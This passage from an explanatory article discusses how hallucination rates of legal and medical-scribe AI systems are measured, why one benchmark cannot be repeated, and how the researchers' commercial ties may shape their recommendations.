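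A written description of the instrument isn't enough to make a measurement repeatable. In the first version of his paper, Ovcharov described a database with 502 million citation links, but the test had used one with 467,000 records. He learned how much this mattered only by rerunning the test on the dense database. By then, a routine update had overwritten the sparse one, so nobody can repeat the original measurement.

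A hospital that reads both of the scribe experiment's published instructions still has to choose a definition of hallucination. It could count every fault worth correcting, or only those that survive a determined attempt to refute them. If it is choosing between products, it could apply both definitions and see whether the ranking changes.

All of these researchers have commercial ties that could affect what they recommend. Augnito benefits from a standard that gives its kind of software a lower error rate, and Bergman and colleagues evaluated their employer's product. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and could gain if buyers start asking how vendors measure errors. They didn't use any Composo product in the census, and the method they recommend is free.

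Ovcharov works for LEX AI, the company behind LEX Chat. The first version of his paper ranked LEX Chat above the other four systems and recommended retrieval on that basis. The new version excludes LEX Chat from the comparison because it searches the same court decisions that the database was built from, which gave it an unfair advantage. The correction is more credible because it goes against his company's interest.
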